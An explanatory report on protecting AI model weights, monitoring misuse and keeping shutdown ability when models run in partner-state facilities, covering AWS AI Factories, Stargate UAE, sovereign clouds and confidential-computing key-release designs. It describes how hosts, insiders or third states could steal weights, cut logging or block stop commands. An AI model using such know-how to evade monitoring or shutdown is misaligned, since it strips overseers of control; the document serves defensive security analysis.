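# Can developers protect model weights and monitor misuse inside sovereign partner facilities?

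## What does a developer give up when its model runs in a partner state's facility?

Most developers of large AI models keep them on servers they own or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. Some governments, banks and state-linked companies want the model in a data centre in their own country, sometimes in their own building. Another state then guards an encrypted copy of the model, supplies the electricity it runs on and has legal authority over it. The developer has to work out how much control it still has over that copy.

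The most valuable part of the copy is the model's weights, the learned numbers that training produces. Anyone who holds them in readable form can run and alter the model without its developer. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explain in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why someone would steal them. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. Inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

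### The parties and what the developer wants to keep

According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2 December 2026), customers of Amazon's cloud division AWS can now run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. The customer supplies floor space and power, and AWS installs and runs the machines. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Turkish bank Akbank are among the organisations looking to use this arrangement. A customer can also share its installation, for instance with agencies across a national AI programme.

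Anthropic is the developer here. AWS is the operator, which administers the machines and software. The customer is the host, which controls the land, the building, the power and physical access. The users are the people who send requests. Elsewhere, one party may hold more than one role. A state-linked company may own the building and also run the machines, and a ministry may be both host and user. A sovereign partner facility is any data centre that runs a developer's model and is owned, guarded or operated by a host state, a company tied to that state, or a customer under its law.

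A developer that runs its model in a partner state's facility wants to keep three abilities. The first is weight secrecy, which means preventing anyone from obtaining a readable copy of the weights without permission. The second is misuse detection, which means learning when somebody uses the model for a forbidden purpose, such as breaking into other people's computers. The third is shutdown, the power to stop the model at the site whether or not the host agrees.

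Theft of the weights defeats all three. A stolen copy running on the thief's own machines sends the developer no logs and needs no key from it, so the thief can abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring", as RAND puts it. The developer also can't recall the copy. In 2024, RAND counted one clear case and one arguable case of such leaks among the leading models of their day.

Keeping the weights secret does not ensure that a developer can monitor use or shut the model down. Amazon states that model providers have no access to customer content in its service. In such an installation, the weights could be safe while Anthropic cannot read any prompts, and some other party or mechanism would have to detect abuse. The American telecommunications agency NTIA describes the same tradeoff in its work on openly published models. Running a model locally spares a hospital or a bank from sharing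 data with the developer, but it also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. A developer can also lose either monitoring or shutdown while keeping the other. It may have a working off switch but lack the evidence to justify using it, or it may see abuse in the logs but find that the host has cut the line that carries the stop command.

### The layers of control

Control over a facility divides into eight layers, and the holder of each has some power over the weights, the logs and the service.

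| Layer | Power over the weights | Power over the logs | Power over the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Reach, open or carry off the machines | Take or destroy the disks that store them | Cut electricity or cooling; keep repair crews out |
| Hardware | Attach probes or swap parts to recover keys or memory | Copy or wipe local storage | Disable or seize processors |
| Firmware (code built into chips and boards) and hypervisor (software that divides a machine among tenants) | Read a running model's memory, unless the processor shields it | Hide activity before any record leaves the machine | Pause, restart or block the model |
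| Control plane (the interfaces for changing machines, permissions and keys) | Give a new account access, or load altered software | Switch logging off or redirect it | Stop the service by command, or decline to |
| Keys | Decrypt any copy of the file | Read encrypted logs, or lock others out | Withhold the key at the next start |
| Network | Let a copy out, or block its exit | Hold back reports to the developer | Cut off users, or the developer's commands |
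| Personnel | Misuse whatever access the job gives | Delete records or ignore alerts | Carry out a shutdown order or refuse it |
| Law | Order a person or company to hand over a copy or a key | Demand the logs, or forbid their export | Order the service to close or to continue |

In the AWS arrangement, the customer holds the first layer and AWS holds most of the next few. AWS says in its published answers about the product that only its own staff may operate the infrastructure. Customers use it through the ordinary console of a larger AWS region, to which the site has a permanent link, and can keep the keys to their own data outside AWS. The answers do not mention the keys to the model weights, which matter most to Anthropic. Amazon's announcement adds only that AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic set. On the published description, the developer directly holds none of the eight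 layers, except possibly the keys, and relies on its agreement with the operator for control.

AWS also offers to apply nationality or security-clearance rules to local staff. A customer will see this as protection against access by foreigners. But since governments grant clearances, it may also give the host government a say in who has physical access to the machines running the developer's model.

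Someone who controls a lower layer of a system can often gain access to the layers above it. RAND finds that physical access to a system leads to meaningful access to its information in most cases. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because an intruder can plant a device that records a password or key the next time a legitimate user logs in. The industry's main answer is confidential computing, which runs the model in an isolated area of the processor that the machine's administrator is not meant to be able to read. This technology is unfinished, and industry and government experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth among the most important tasks in AI security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds that the threat models of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. AWS says that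 its personnel have no mechanism for logging in to the host machines or reading their memory, but this assurance does not cover a technician working for the building's owner who opens the case.

The size of frontier model weights gives the developer some protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that the weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and a thief will struggle to send them out unnoticed. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel (the power draw, radio emissions or other physical traces of a working machine), but RAND warns that a decryption key, which is only a few dozen bytes long, could leak that way. Size also helps only if the defender monitors what leaves the facility. A host can carry encrypted disks out of its own building, after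 which it needs only the key to read the weights.

Control of the site mainly gives the partner state power to disrupt the service, but outsiders can disrupt it too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, interrupting power and setting off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. The United Arab Emirates has since begun to revise its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

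Law differs from the other layers because it can compel the people who control them. Brookings notes that host governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. A court can order whoever holds an encryption key to decrypt a file, but only if that person or company is within its reach, which depends largely on where the key-holder lives and has assets.

Hosts worry about the same layers for the opposite reason, that a foreign party may control them. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on distributed inference, argues that local hardware does not make a deployment sovereign if it depends on foreign authentication, software updates, control planes or keys. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) distinguishes relying on a foreign-operated service from having a model that a state can run under its own control. It advises planners to keep lawfully obtained open weights,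 and the capacity to run them, as a fallback. The hosts' worry is reasonable, because the developer and the host cannot both have final control over the same key, and a switch that lets a developer stop a misused model also lets the developer or its government stop a ministry's or a hospital's service in a dispute.

### The five security levels

RAND's report is also the origin of the scale on which most discussion of weight security now rests. Nevo and colleagues catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level to match each class:

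- SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic professionals, such as a capable hacking group that gives the target low priority. Its threat model leaves out insiders.
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which can each mount more than 100 such operations a year.
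- SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and adds confidential computing at SL4. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from an industry task force that wants to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. It defines the attacker as about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

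The upper end of the scale rests on judgements about which RAND's experts disagreed. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are useful as a common vocabulary, but a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 deserves more scrutiny than a claim to have reached SL2.

### Why a host state is a different kind of attacker

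The scale has another important limit for partner facilities, because most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign government that tries to take the weights in secret. RAND warns that organisations will have "a significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told the news outlet Transformer that he expects much the same difficulty if American companies build abroad.

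A host state has advantages that an ordinary thief lacks. A thief has to get into the building, which RAND considers risky because the police may catch the intruder and courts often punish physical crime more heavily than hacking. A host state already has access to the building and controls the police. It can study the site for years, buy similar machines to practise on, and choose which night a maintenance crew reports a fault. It also has legal authority over people, and RAND, which lists extortion as a method of attack, notes that states can jail their targets. RAND reports that on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country, where they held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

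The security level that racks would merit in the developer's home country would therefore not carry over to identical racks abroad. SL5 poses a particular problem because RAND expects that reaching it will take help from the national security community, and at a partner site the local security services are the host's.

Most hosts have strong reasons not to misuse their access, even if they are capable of it. A state that seized the weights could expect to lose updates, chips and access to the next model, and RAND notes that an openly military takeover would probably provoke significant retaliation. Brookings does not regard foreign hosting as unacceptable in itself, and expects the risk to vary with the operator, the workload and the host's alignment with the United States. But relying on these incentives is risky, because relations between states can deteriorate faster than anyone can relocate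 a data centre.

### Three kinds of host threat

A hostile host is a state that itself decides to take the weights, read the traffic or keep the model running against the developer's wishes. It can then use every layer it controls, along with its laws, against the developer at once. The developer is left with defences that do not need the host's cooperation, such as keys held abroad, tamper-resistant hardware and the threat of withholding future models.

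A penetrated host honours its agreement with the developer, but a third state has infiltrated its facility or its ministries. The host's police and courts are on the developer's side, and the weak point is its counter-intelligence. IAPS considers data centres outside the West especially vulnerable to attack, and notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years. Attackers can also get in through contractors. The thieves who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into the systems of its air-conditioning supplier. In a partner facility, the host may well choose such suppliers.

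In the mildest case, the host is loyal but someone employed by the host, the operator or the developer is not. This case is the mildest because one person's access is limited and SL3 already covers insiders. RAND explains that a recruiter can hide which government is behind an approach and invent a cause that suits the employee's convictions. The employee may therefore be working for a third state while believing that the theft serves openness or safety.

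From abroad, a developer may be unable to tell the three apart, because any of them could explain a gap in the logs or a missing disk. A hostile host would also have a strong incentive to blame a rogue technician. A contract that leaves investigations to the host therefore protects the developer only if the host is honest and competent.

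## Who owns and operates the facilities in use today?

Companies publish a lot about who owns and runs the data centres that host their models, but very little about who can decrypt the weights. Five arrangements cover most of the range in late 2026. They differ mainly in who administers the machines, which may be an American cloud company, a local partner or the host's own security-cleared staff. Some of the best-known projects had no confirmed model running in them by early December.

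### AWS AI Factories

In December 2025, AWS launched AI Factories, which are AWS machines installed inside a customer's data centre. It added Claude a year later. On its product page, AWS now also offers OpenAI's models, with inference "running entirely within your own data center". Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes both Claude and OpenAI's models as "becoming available". The product page does not name the OpenAI models, so they could be ones whose weights anyone can already download, which would leave OpenAI no secret weights to protect.

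AWS will install an AI Factory in a building the customer owns or in space it leases from a data centre landlord. In leased space, the landlord controls physical access and power, and may have no contract with the developer. Installation takes about three to six months once the space is ready. Prompts and answers can stay on site. But the customer manages the site through the console of an AWS region it selects, and if that region is in another country, part of the control plane is there too.

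AWS also tells customers that they can use the models on the site without negotiating separate agreements with the developers. The host therefore probably makes any promises about repairs, inspections or access to the building to AWS, so Anthropic could enforce them only through AWS.

AWS says that the hardware and firmware enforce restrictions so that "no one, including AWS" can access a customer's sensitive workloads, such as prompts. This is consistent with Anthropic's documentation, which says that Anthropic processes customers' requests in one version of Claude sold through AWS, while AWS processes them in the others, which run on its model service, Bedrock. AI Factories use Bedrock, so a customer who runs Claude in its own building also appears to be choosing a version in which Anthropic handles none of the traffic.

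Little outside evidence supports AWS's assurances. AWS says it keeps its own staff out of running machines, which it calls "zero operator access". KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German trade-press analysis, looked for an independent check of this claim and found none. AWS reports on its security blog that the cybersecurity firm NCC Group validated the design of Nitro, the hardware and firmware that enforce the restriction. But the post covers Nitro in general and does not mention Nitro v7, the version Amazon cites for AI Factories. A design review also cannot establish how well AWS and a customer will protect a particular building.

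KIberblick also found no statement on who owns the copy of the weights at the site, or on whether a customer could take it elsewhere. Neither company describes a mode that works without a network. According to KIberblick, Anthropic says an AI Factory connects after launch to the AWS services the customer already uses. New models arrive when they appear in AWS's regions, and the two companies decide which countries get which models. KIberblick concludes that customers now have a much better answer when they ask whether the provider can see their data, but no assurance that they could carry on if the provider were no longer willing or permitted to supply the model. A developer will find that second point reassuring, but it leaves open whether a model already installed at the site would stop working or only stop receiving updates.

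It is not clear that anyone runs Claude this way yet. Amazon describes Akbank and the other organisations it names, including the Brazilian legal software company Forlex, only as "looking to bring Claude on-premises". *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Akbank is already using it for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is safer to rely on, because Amazon would have good reason to announce a working customer if it had one.

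Some of the interested hosts have close ties to a state. Brazil's government controls Petrobras. AWS is also building an AI Factory in the new "AI Zone" of Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. AWS quotes Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, calling it the beginning of a "multi-gigawatt journey", but he doesn't mention Claude or any other model. If a proprietary model is deployed there, the host will be much closer to a government than a private bank is.

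### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a far larger project, and its partners have disclosed less about it. It is a planned 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, costing about $30 billion, and the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that the Emirati authorities are now redesigning after Iran's attacks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) identifies G42, an Emirati AI company, as the leader of a consortium with American partners. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025) names the cloud company Oracle, the chip designer Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners.

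Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, The Straits Times reports. A developer would therefore find it hard to treat G42, which builds the site, as separate from the state that could give it orders. The Emirati government has also agreed with Washington to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States, in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. The host would put this wider bargain at risk if it took the model weights.

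OpenAI and Oracle are widely expected to operate the cluster, but OpenAI does not say so in its announcement, and The Straits Times describes Oracle only as G42's partner. If only OpenAI and Oracle employees administer the machines, G42 would control the building and the power supply but would have to attack the system to reach the control plane. If G42's staff help administer them, G42 would start with legitimate access to several layers of the system. OpenAI also does not say who would hold the keys to the weights, who could read prompts or who could take the cluster offline.

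The cluster may serve many people outside the UAE. OpenAI says that the site could provide computing capacity within a 2,000-mile radius, where up to half the world's population lives. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Prompts from people in other countries would then pass through machines housed and powered by a company close to the Emirati state. The governments of those countries would have little say over the host or the developer.

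The UAE plans to make ChatGPT available nationwide. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to leading models. As the UAE moves more of its administration onto the cluster, it would lose more if a foreign company switched the models off.

There seems to be no public confirmation that any of this capacity is running. In 2025 OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live during 2026. G42 said in September that work was progressing as planned. The Straits Times in September and EconoTimes in late October reported that the capacity was still due before the end of the year. The wire release *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), carried by IT Business Net on 17 November, more cautiously described the 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year".

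### Clouds that local staff run

In other arrangements, an American company supplies the technology and local people administer it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a market survey for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), sorts "sovereign" clouds by how much control the American company gives up. At one end, the company owns and runs everything but adds safeguards such as encryption keys that the customer keeps outside the cloud. In the middle, a national company operates the cloud. At the other end, security-cleared local personnel manage a cloud that is air-gapped, meaning it has no outside network connection.

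With Google Distributed Cloud, the customer can run Google's technology on its own premises or in another secure facility, disconnected from Google's global cloud and in some cases from the internet. Buyers are mostly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure. In Malaysia, a local company, DNeX, operates such systems.

Google also sells its Gemini models for this platform, so it both develops the model and supplies the platform. It therefore doesn't depend on an intermediary, as Anthropic does with AWS. But once the platform is disconnected, Google cannot receive logs in real time or send a stop command, and the people on site work for the host or its contractor. Google must build any control it keeps into the machines before they arrive, or into updates that someone later carries in by hand.

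Customers buy air-gapped systems partly to prevent a foreign supplier from switching them off. Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of these systems are, and note that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a foreign "kill switch" because they rely so heavily on American cloud technology. Outsiders have little way to check, because governments keep many of the deployments secret. AWS's work for British intelligence agencies is one of the few publicly known cases.

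Two French companies, S3NS and Bleu, operate clouds built on American technology. S3NS uses Google's technology and is mostly owned by the French defence and electronics group Thales. Bleu uses Microsoft's and is a joint venture of the telecoms operator Orange and the IT services firm Capgemini. Each company manages administrative access to its cloud, largely for legal reasons. American authorities can use the CLOUD Act to demand data from companies within their jurisdiction, and the founders want French ownership to put the data beyond that law's reach. Both companies have sought SecNumCloud, France's highest security qualification for cloud services.

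The same legal shield would be a drawback for an American developer that placed its weights with S3NS or Bleu, because the administrators would work for a firm over which American courts have little power. Many developers might accept that in France, which has independent courts and close ties to the United States. Google and Microsoft would also keep some influence, because the French companies run their software. Meinhardt and colleagues name no proprietary AI model that runs on either cloud, so the question may still be hypothetical.

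### A cloud that the provider owns

AWS owns all of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, but only EU residents operate it, from inside the EU. AWS intends to require EU citizenship in future. It built the cloud to be physically and logically separate from its other data centres.

The site is not a sovereign partner facility, because no state or customer owns, guards or operates it. A developer that puts weights there deals only with AWS for the building, the machines and the control plane. The staff may be European, but they report to AWS, and the host government has power over the site mainly through its laws. This arrangement is simpler to secure than an AI Factory in a customer's building, where AWS runs the machines but someone else controls physical access.

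Meinhardt and colleagues judge that AWS's European service gives European governments narrower protection against foreign legal demands than S3NS or Bleu does, because AWS remains the owner. AWS and Microsoft have both promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. The Stanford researchers read these promises as at least an implicit admission that the services remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

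### How much independence the host gains

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on those companies. They examined the five companies' flagship programmes and a looser selection of smaller firms, using public information up to June 2026. They find that buyers benefit because sensitive data stays in the country and some local developers get access to advanced chips for the first time. But the buyers still rely on the same suppliers for hardware, software and new models, and on the US government for export permission. Most of the smaller companies that advertise sovereignty also build on foreign technology.

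Under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for partner governments, partners can adapt its models to local languages and needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. The researchers counted 18 of these partnerships, about half of them involving Stargate data centres. OpenAI has shelved the British one on its own initiative, which shows that a host can lose its supplier before the facility opens. OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", yet its first major Stargate partner was the UAE, which the American monitoring group Freedom House classes as "not free". OpenAI argues that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal.

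Nvidia uses the term "AI factories" for its packages of chips, networking and software, which the researchers found in 25 countries. It also supplies models with open weights, which give buyers a different kind of independence because they can run the models as they like. Those buyers depend heavily on Nvidia's chips, and moving to another supplier is expensive, but no developer needs to hide the weights from them or keep a way to switch the model off. Disputes over keys and off switches come with proprietary models, and hosts accept these disputes because they want the models' abilities.

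The survey looks at dependence from the customer's side. Much of that dependence gives the developer leverage, but in several of the arrangements a cloud company has at least as much. In an AI Factory, AWS runs the machines, deals with the customer, and earns money from chips and storage as well as from Claude. If Anthropic wanted to withdraw from a site over suspected misuse, AWS might have commercial reasons to act more slowly.

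The survey is based on companies' public statements, so it is good evidence of who is supposed to own and operate each cloud but weak evidence of whether the technical barriers hold.

### The arrangements compared

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the companies do not give the information on their own pages about the offer. "Not surveyed" means only that Meinhardt and colleagues do not address the point, and the companies may have disclosed it elsewhere. The column on keys covers the keys that decrypt the model weights, not customers' keys for their own data. The entries on disconnection are mostly inferences from who controls the power supply and the control plane, not from any published contract.

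| Arrangement | Owner of the site | Operator | Holder of the weight keys | Who can read prompts | Who can disconnect the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Factories with Claude or OpenAI models | The customer or its landlord | AWS | Not disclosed | The customer; AWS says that neither it nor the developer can | AWS through the control plane; the customer or landlord by cutting power; the developer's own means not disclosed |
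| Stargate UAE (no confirmed operation by early December 2026) | G42 leads the consortium; exact ownership not disclosed | OpenAI and Oracle expected; not stated in OpenAI's announcement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; whoever controls the site could cut power |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | The customer, or the owner of another secure facility | Cleared local personnel, such as DNeX's in Malaysia | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Local staff; Google has no network route to a fully disconnected site |
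| S3NS and Bleu | Site ownership not surveyed; Thales owns most of S3NS, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu | The French companies | Not surveyed; no proprietary model named | Not surveyed | The French companies; Google's and Microsoft's means not surveyed |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS, through German subsidiaries | AWS staff resident in the EU | Not surveyed | The customer; AWS says that its staff cannot reach customer data on its machines | AWS |

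## How can a model run on a machine whose owner must not see it?

The companies in these arrangements disclose little about who can decrypt the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains how a developer could run a model on hardware that someone else controls and keep the weights from the host. The paper presents a reference design and lists its risks, but it does not describe what Anthropic has installed at any customer's site.

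The design serves three parties. The developer wants to hide the weights from the operator and the users. The users want to hide their prompts and answers from the operator and the developer. The operator wants to assure the developer and the users that it can't read the weights, prompts or answers. A system can protect the weights without protecting the prompts, or the other way round.

### Why the weights have to become readable

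A host cannot use encrypted weights without the key. But to answer a prompt, the processor has to multiply the prompt's numbers by the weights, and it can do this at a useful speed only if both are unencrypted. So while the model runs, a readable copy of the weights exists somewhere in the host's building.

Cryptography can hide a model from the owner of the machine running it, but the available methods are far too slow. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer. Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several parties so that none of them sees all the data. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put the overhead of both methods at two to four orders of magnitude. With that overhead, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

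The practical alternative is confidential computing, which makes the weights readable only inside an isolated area of the chip called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. The hardware stops even the operating system from reading the enclave's memory and switches off the debugging tools that could expose a running program. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside.

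*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how chips made by AMD can hide a running program from the machine's owner. The program runs in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share physical hardware with others. A small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and the chip encrypts everything that the virtual machine writes to memory. The hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, never receives the key. The hardware also detects attempts to swap pieces of memory or restore old versions. At launch, the small processor calculates a fingerprint of the starting software, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters that software. It signs the measurement with a key derived from secrets that AMD fixed in the chip at the factory, so anyone with AMD's certificates can check the signature from abroad.

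### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design uses attestation to decide who gets the decryption key. It works in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key management system (KMS), a service that holds keys and uses them only under set conditions.
2. The developer ships the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to the site, where the host can store them on ordinary disks.
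3. The operator's software starts the enclave program in a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program is a general-purpose loader and contains no secrets.
4. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The hardware signs an attestation that contains both the measurement and the public key.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with those the developer has approved. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the program's public key and sends it back.
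6. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts to serve requests.

The fresh public key protects the reply from the host, whose network carries all these messages. The host can record the reply but cannot decrypt it, because the private key exists only in the TEE's memory. If the host puts its own public key into the attestation, the signature no longer matches and the KMS refuses the request.

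The company Manifold Labs uses a similar procedure to rent out computers that belong to anonymous strangers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Manifold and Intel staff, describes the process. Manifold encrypts an entire virtual machine under its own random key and records the measurement it expects. When the owner starts the machine, a small program sends an attestation to Intel's verification service before the main operating system loads, and the disk stays locked unless everything matches. The machine must attest again about every 72 minutes, each time including a new random number from the checker so that the owner cannot replay an old attestation.

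### One request from end to end

Suppose a bank employee asks the model to summarise a loan contract. The employee's software first obtains the enclave's attestation and checks that the bank has approved the program. It then encrypts the contract so that only the enclave can read it, and sends it across the building's network. The operator's software forwards the request and can detect its arrival time and size, but not its contents.

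Inside the TEE, the program decrypts the contract and converts it into tokens. On an Nvidia system, it then encrypts the tokens with a key it shares with the GPU (the chip that does most of the calculation) and puts them in unprotected memory that both can access. The GPU fetches the tokens and decrypts them in its own protected memory, where the weights already are. It produces the answer token by token, and each token returns by the same route. The program then encrypts the answer so that only the employee's software can decrypt it.

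Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler version, in which the operator's front end decrypts the request and passes it to the enclave. This version protects the weights equally well but lets the operator read every prompt. In the fully encrypted version, any check for misuse has to run inside the enclave or on the user's side.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

The CPU, the machine's main processor, is too slow to run a large model alone, so the weights have to move to accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips. Some accelerators have their own TEE. They receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and attest to their own state, so the host can intercept only encrypted traffic between the CPU and the accelerator.

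If an accelerator lacks these features, the operator can bridge it to the TEE on the CPU. Either the hardware allows only that TEE to use the accelerator, or the operator treats the whole virtual machine as the enclave. Data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight". It also works only if the accelerator's memory is isolated and its debugging features are off.

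Nvidia GPUs have natively supported trusted execution environments (TEEs) since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested this support in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, and found that the GPU still depends on a TEE on the CPU, which handles the data before the GPU receives it. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's TEE could therefore expose the weights even if Nvidia's design were sound.

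The researchers found no leak of the weights themselves, but some other information did leak. The H100 encrypts the contents of commands but leaves many of their labels and counters readable. A hostile host could use these to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to make it repeat or skip commands. When the researchers scanned the GPU's control registers from outside, 1,042 fields still returned values in confidential mode, and Nvidia has not published what those fields do.

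Earlier researchers could not fully examine the route that carries the weights, because Nvidia keeps that part of its software closed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) later supplied part of the missing evidence. Asad and Grunseid copied about 8 gigabytes off a newer GPU and saw a matching volume pass through the decryption software, which indicates that the GPU had encrypted the data before sending it.

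Someone also has to check the GPU's attestation. According to Gu and colleagues, the standard procedure compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from Nvidia and queries an online Nvidia service for revoked certificates. An air-gapped site cannot reach that service, so its operator would need another way to learn that a chip or a software version is no longer safe.

### Many GPUs and the cost of protecting them

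A large model runs on several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia left this traffic unencrypted in Hopper's multi-GPU mode to preserve speed. Manifold's software uses the same mode, so the strangers who own its machines may be able to tap the traffic between GPUs.

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested it on a server with eight B300 GPUs. They ran workloads for two protected customers side by side, and each customer saw only its own pair of GPUs. But the host still runs the program that configures the switches between the GPUs, and the attestation does not cover that program or its routing tables. A developer therefore cannot verify where the traffic goes and has to rely on the encryption to keep it unreadable.

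Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's main memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that it does and that the H100 does not. Yin and Wang say the memory is protected by a firewall and not encrypted, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only the H100. They also cite their own finding that memory-heavy work ran at 91% of normal speed, but this would also be consistent with fast hardware encryption. The firewall keeps the host's software out either way, but encryption would matter if the host were willing to take the hardware apart.

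How much protection slows a model depends mostly on how well engineers tune the software. Yin and Wang found that calculation on the GPU ran at almost full speed, while typical language-model workloads lost 13–27% of their throughput. The delay came from many small transfers between the CPU and the GPU. For one model, changing one setting raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection.

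Asad and Grunseid measured speed losses of 30–40% with standard software on B200 GPUs, but only 1–3% after tuning. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Training slowed more, by 10–13%. Both papers come from confidential computing companies, and Asad and Grunseid say they did not test whether the protection holds. Even so, the results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason for a developer to leave the protection off.

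Neither team measured a model spread over several servers, a setup the largest models may need. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, and a frontier model's weights can take up more than that. The results also do not cover Rubin, Blackwell's successor.

### AWS's own chips

Claude may run on different hardware in different AI Factories, which contain Nvidia GPUs, AWS's own Trainium chips or both, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*. Amazon told reporters that Nitro v7, the newest version of its isolation hardware, is one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run on customers' premises.

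AWS promises that its own staff cannot reach customers' data, and AWSInsider (2024) reported that this promise covered Trainium chips. AWS (2025) then gave customers a way to check part of that promise. A customer can build a machine image with a known measurement, verify that a running machine matches it, and have AWS's KMS release keys only to machines that match. The feature covers machines with AI chips and GPUs.

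This looks like the bridged approach, with the whole virtual machine as the enclave. AWS's announcement does not make clear whether Trainium encrypts its memory or its connections to other chips, and there seem to be no public measurements of the performance overhead comparable to those for Nvidia. Outsiders have also had almost no time to examine the latest hardware, Nitro v7 and Trainium4, which AWS presented on 1 December 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). The evidence for Trainium is therefore weaker than for Nvidia's GPUs, although this does not show that the protection itself is weaker.

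### Where to keep the key

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights only if the key management service (KMS) releases the decryption key to that TEE alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to host the KMS, which differ mainly in whom the developer has to trust.

| Place for the KMS | Whom the developer must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | The provider, and everyone who can administer the developer's account | Anyone who can edit the key policy can obtain the weights |
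| A machine the developer owns | The developer's own staff and engineering | Mistakes in storing keys or checking attestations; a connection over outside networks |
| Inside the TEE | The chip maker and the authors of the enclave program | Hard to build; the key may not survive a restart |

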